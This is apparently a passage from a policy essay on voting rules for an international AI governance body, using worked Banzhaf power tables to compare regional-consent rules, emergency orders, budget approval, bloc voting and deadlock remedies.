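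An AI council could send a draft back for one eight-week review if, for example, three of eight regions objected. That delay is tolerable for a new standard, although the time horizon of AI models would grow by about 40% in that time at the growth rate METR estimates. The delay would be dangerous in an emergency. Opponents could also use it to give a developer time to release a model before the rule took effect. A freeze on releases during the review would prevent that, but it would give the developer's government a reason to oppose any right to delay.

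### Requiring regional consent

The strongest device is a rule that a decision fails unless enough regional members support it. The Montreal Protocol's separate majorities and the Seabed Council's chambers work in a similar way. Decisions under both are normally made by consensus, so it is impossible to say how often these voting rules have changed a result, although they may have led negotiators to soften proposals. No study isolates their effect on compliance.

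The five-member council used earlier to illustrate the Banzhaf index can show what such a rule does. A, B and C vote with 4, 4 and 3 votes, and a standard needs 8 of these 11. Suppose that D and E, the regional members, also get a say, and at least one of them must agree. A and B must both support the standard, because neither can reach 8 with C alone. That leaves six winning coalitions:

| Winning coalition | Members whose departure makes it lose |
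|---|---|
| A, B, D | A, B, D |
| A, B, E | A, B, E |
| A, B, D, E | A, B |
| A, B, C, D | A, B, D |
| A, B, C, E | A, B, E |
| A, B, C, D, E | A, B |

A and B each appear six times in the last column, D and E twice each, and C never, for a total of 16. A and B therefore have 37.5% of the power each, and D and E have 12.5% each. D and E had almost the same share when all five members voted and a standard needed 9 of 13 votes. C still has three votes but no power, so a middle-sized state has no reason to prefer this reform to an advisory role for the regions.

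C would gain if the drafters also lowered the number of votes needed from 8 to 7, because any two of the three large members could then reach it. A and B would each lose their veto, so they would probably refuse.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Share of possible coalitions that win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E only advise, 8 of 11 needed | 50% | 50% | 0% | no vote | no vote | 25% |
| At least one of D and E agrees, 8 of 11 needed | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 19% |
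| Both D and E agree, 8 of 11 needed | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| At least one of D and E agrees, 7 of 11 needed | 23% | 23% | 23% | 15% | 15% | 37.5% |

With only two regions, a literal "majority of regions" would mean both of them. Each would have as much power as A or B, and very few coalitions could pass anything. A real treaty would need more regions or a rule, like the one in the example, that requires less than a majority of them.

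### Splitting decisions by type

Few decisions are both urgent and permanent, so a body could require regional consent only where there is time to get it. The Seabed Authority has something similar. Its Secretary-General can take temporary measures against serious harm to the marine environment, which last for up to 90 days or until the Council decides what to do. An AI body might divide its decisions like this:

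| Decision | Who decides | Regional role | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Small council | Immediate notice and the reasons | The order lapses after 30 days |
| New details for an existing test | Technical body | A written reply, and one review on request | The new details apply after the review |
| New standard or threshold | Small council | Enough regions must agree | The old standard stays in force |
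| Budget | Small council proposes | Enough regions must agree | Last year's budget continues |

In the five-member example, A and B could immediately order a developer to hold back a dangerous model, but they would need the support of D or E to turn the order into a standard. The thirty-day limit follows the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, but here an extension would need regional consent.

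Dividing decisions by urgency would give most regions a say on the rules that last longest. The plan by Velasco and colleagues for the AI summits instead divides the work by subject, which would leave those regions with no say on frontier AI.

Small councils have an incentive to call ordinary decisions emergencies. A treaty could limit this by barring a second order on the same facts without regional consent. Forethought observes that organisations usually have their strictest voting rules for money, security and treaty changes, but under this plan the fewest states would make a security decision. A and B could each veto an emergency order, but other states would have little protection. A state hosting a data centre, for example, might have to shut it down for a month without having had a vote. Compensation for a mistaken order would make that easier to accept.

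The right to approve the budget could be as valuable to regional members as the right to approve standards. Poorer regions could insist on money for their own experts, which the Codex fund could not guarantee. The largest contributors would object that other members could delay spending they do not pay for. Continuing last year's budget during a dispute would keep the inspectors working, at least until their costs rose.

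### Leaks, captured regions and deadlock

Opponents of wider voting can point to the risk of leaks. When the United States excluded South Africa from the G20, Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused South Africa of disclosing confidential information, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* (2025). A leaked test for cyberattacks could do far more damage than a leaked communiqué. If only a few cleared experts could see the test, each region could nominate one to tell its delegates whether the test was sound. Rubio's accusation came during a wider political quarrel, so a treaty should require an independent finding before anyone loses access over a leak.

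Bloc voting is harder to deal with. Suppose D always votes with A, perhaps because it depends on A's chips. Whenever A supports a standard, D's vote meets the requirement for regional consent, so E's vote never matters. A and B are back to 50% each, as if the regions could only advise. A region can also follow its largest member, which might leave its smaller states with less influence than they would have alone.

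More regions would make capture harder. If five of eight had to agree, A would need five reliable followers to be sure of meeting the requirement, although four could block a standard. A treaty can't prevent governments from voting with an ally, but it could at least require each region to publish how it reached its position and how its members divided, so that the others could see whom its vote represented.

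Supporters of a small council worry most about deadlock. The UN climate summit in Antalya in November 2026 ran two days late and ended without its main agreement. Bociurkiw's *The World Order Is Running on Empty* describes island states as having enough leverage to block a weak deal but too little to win a strong one. Regions in an AI body could have the same problem. If they rejected a threshold they thought too lenient, they might be left with an older and even more lenient one.

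The climate talks need consensus, however, so a handful of governments can stop a decision. A rule that five of eight regions must agree would let the council proceed over three objections. Drafters could also copy Intelsat, the satellite organisation, which required fewer extra votes after 60 days. Under a similar rule, four regions would suffice if the first vote failed. To protect regions that want a stricter standard, the treaty could let them put their own text to a vote. A and B could still veto that text, but they would have to do so openly.
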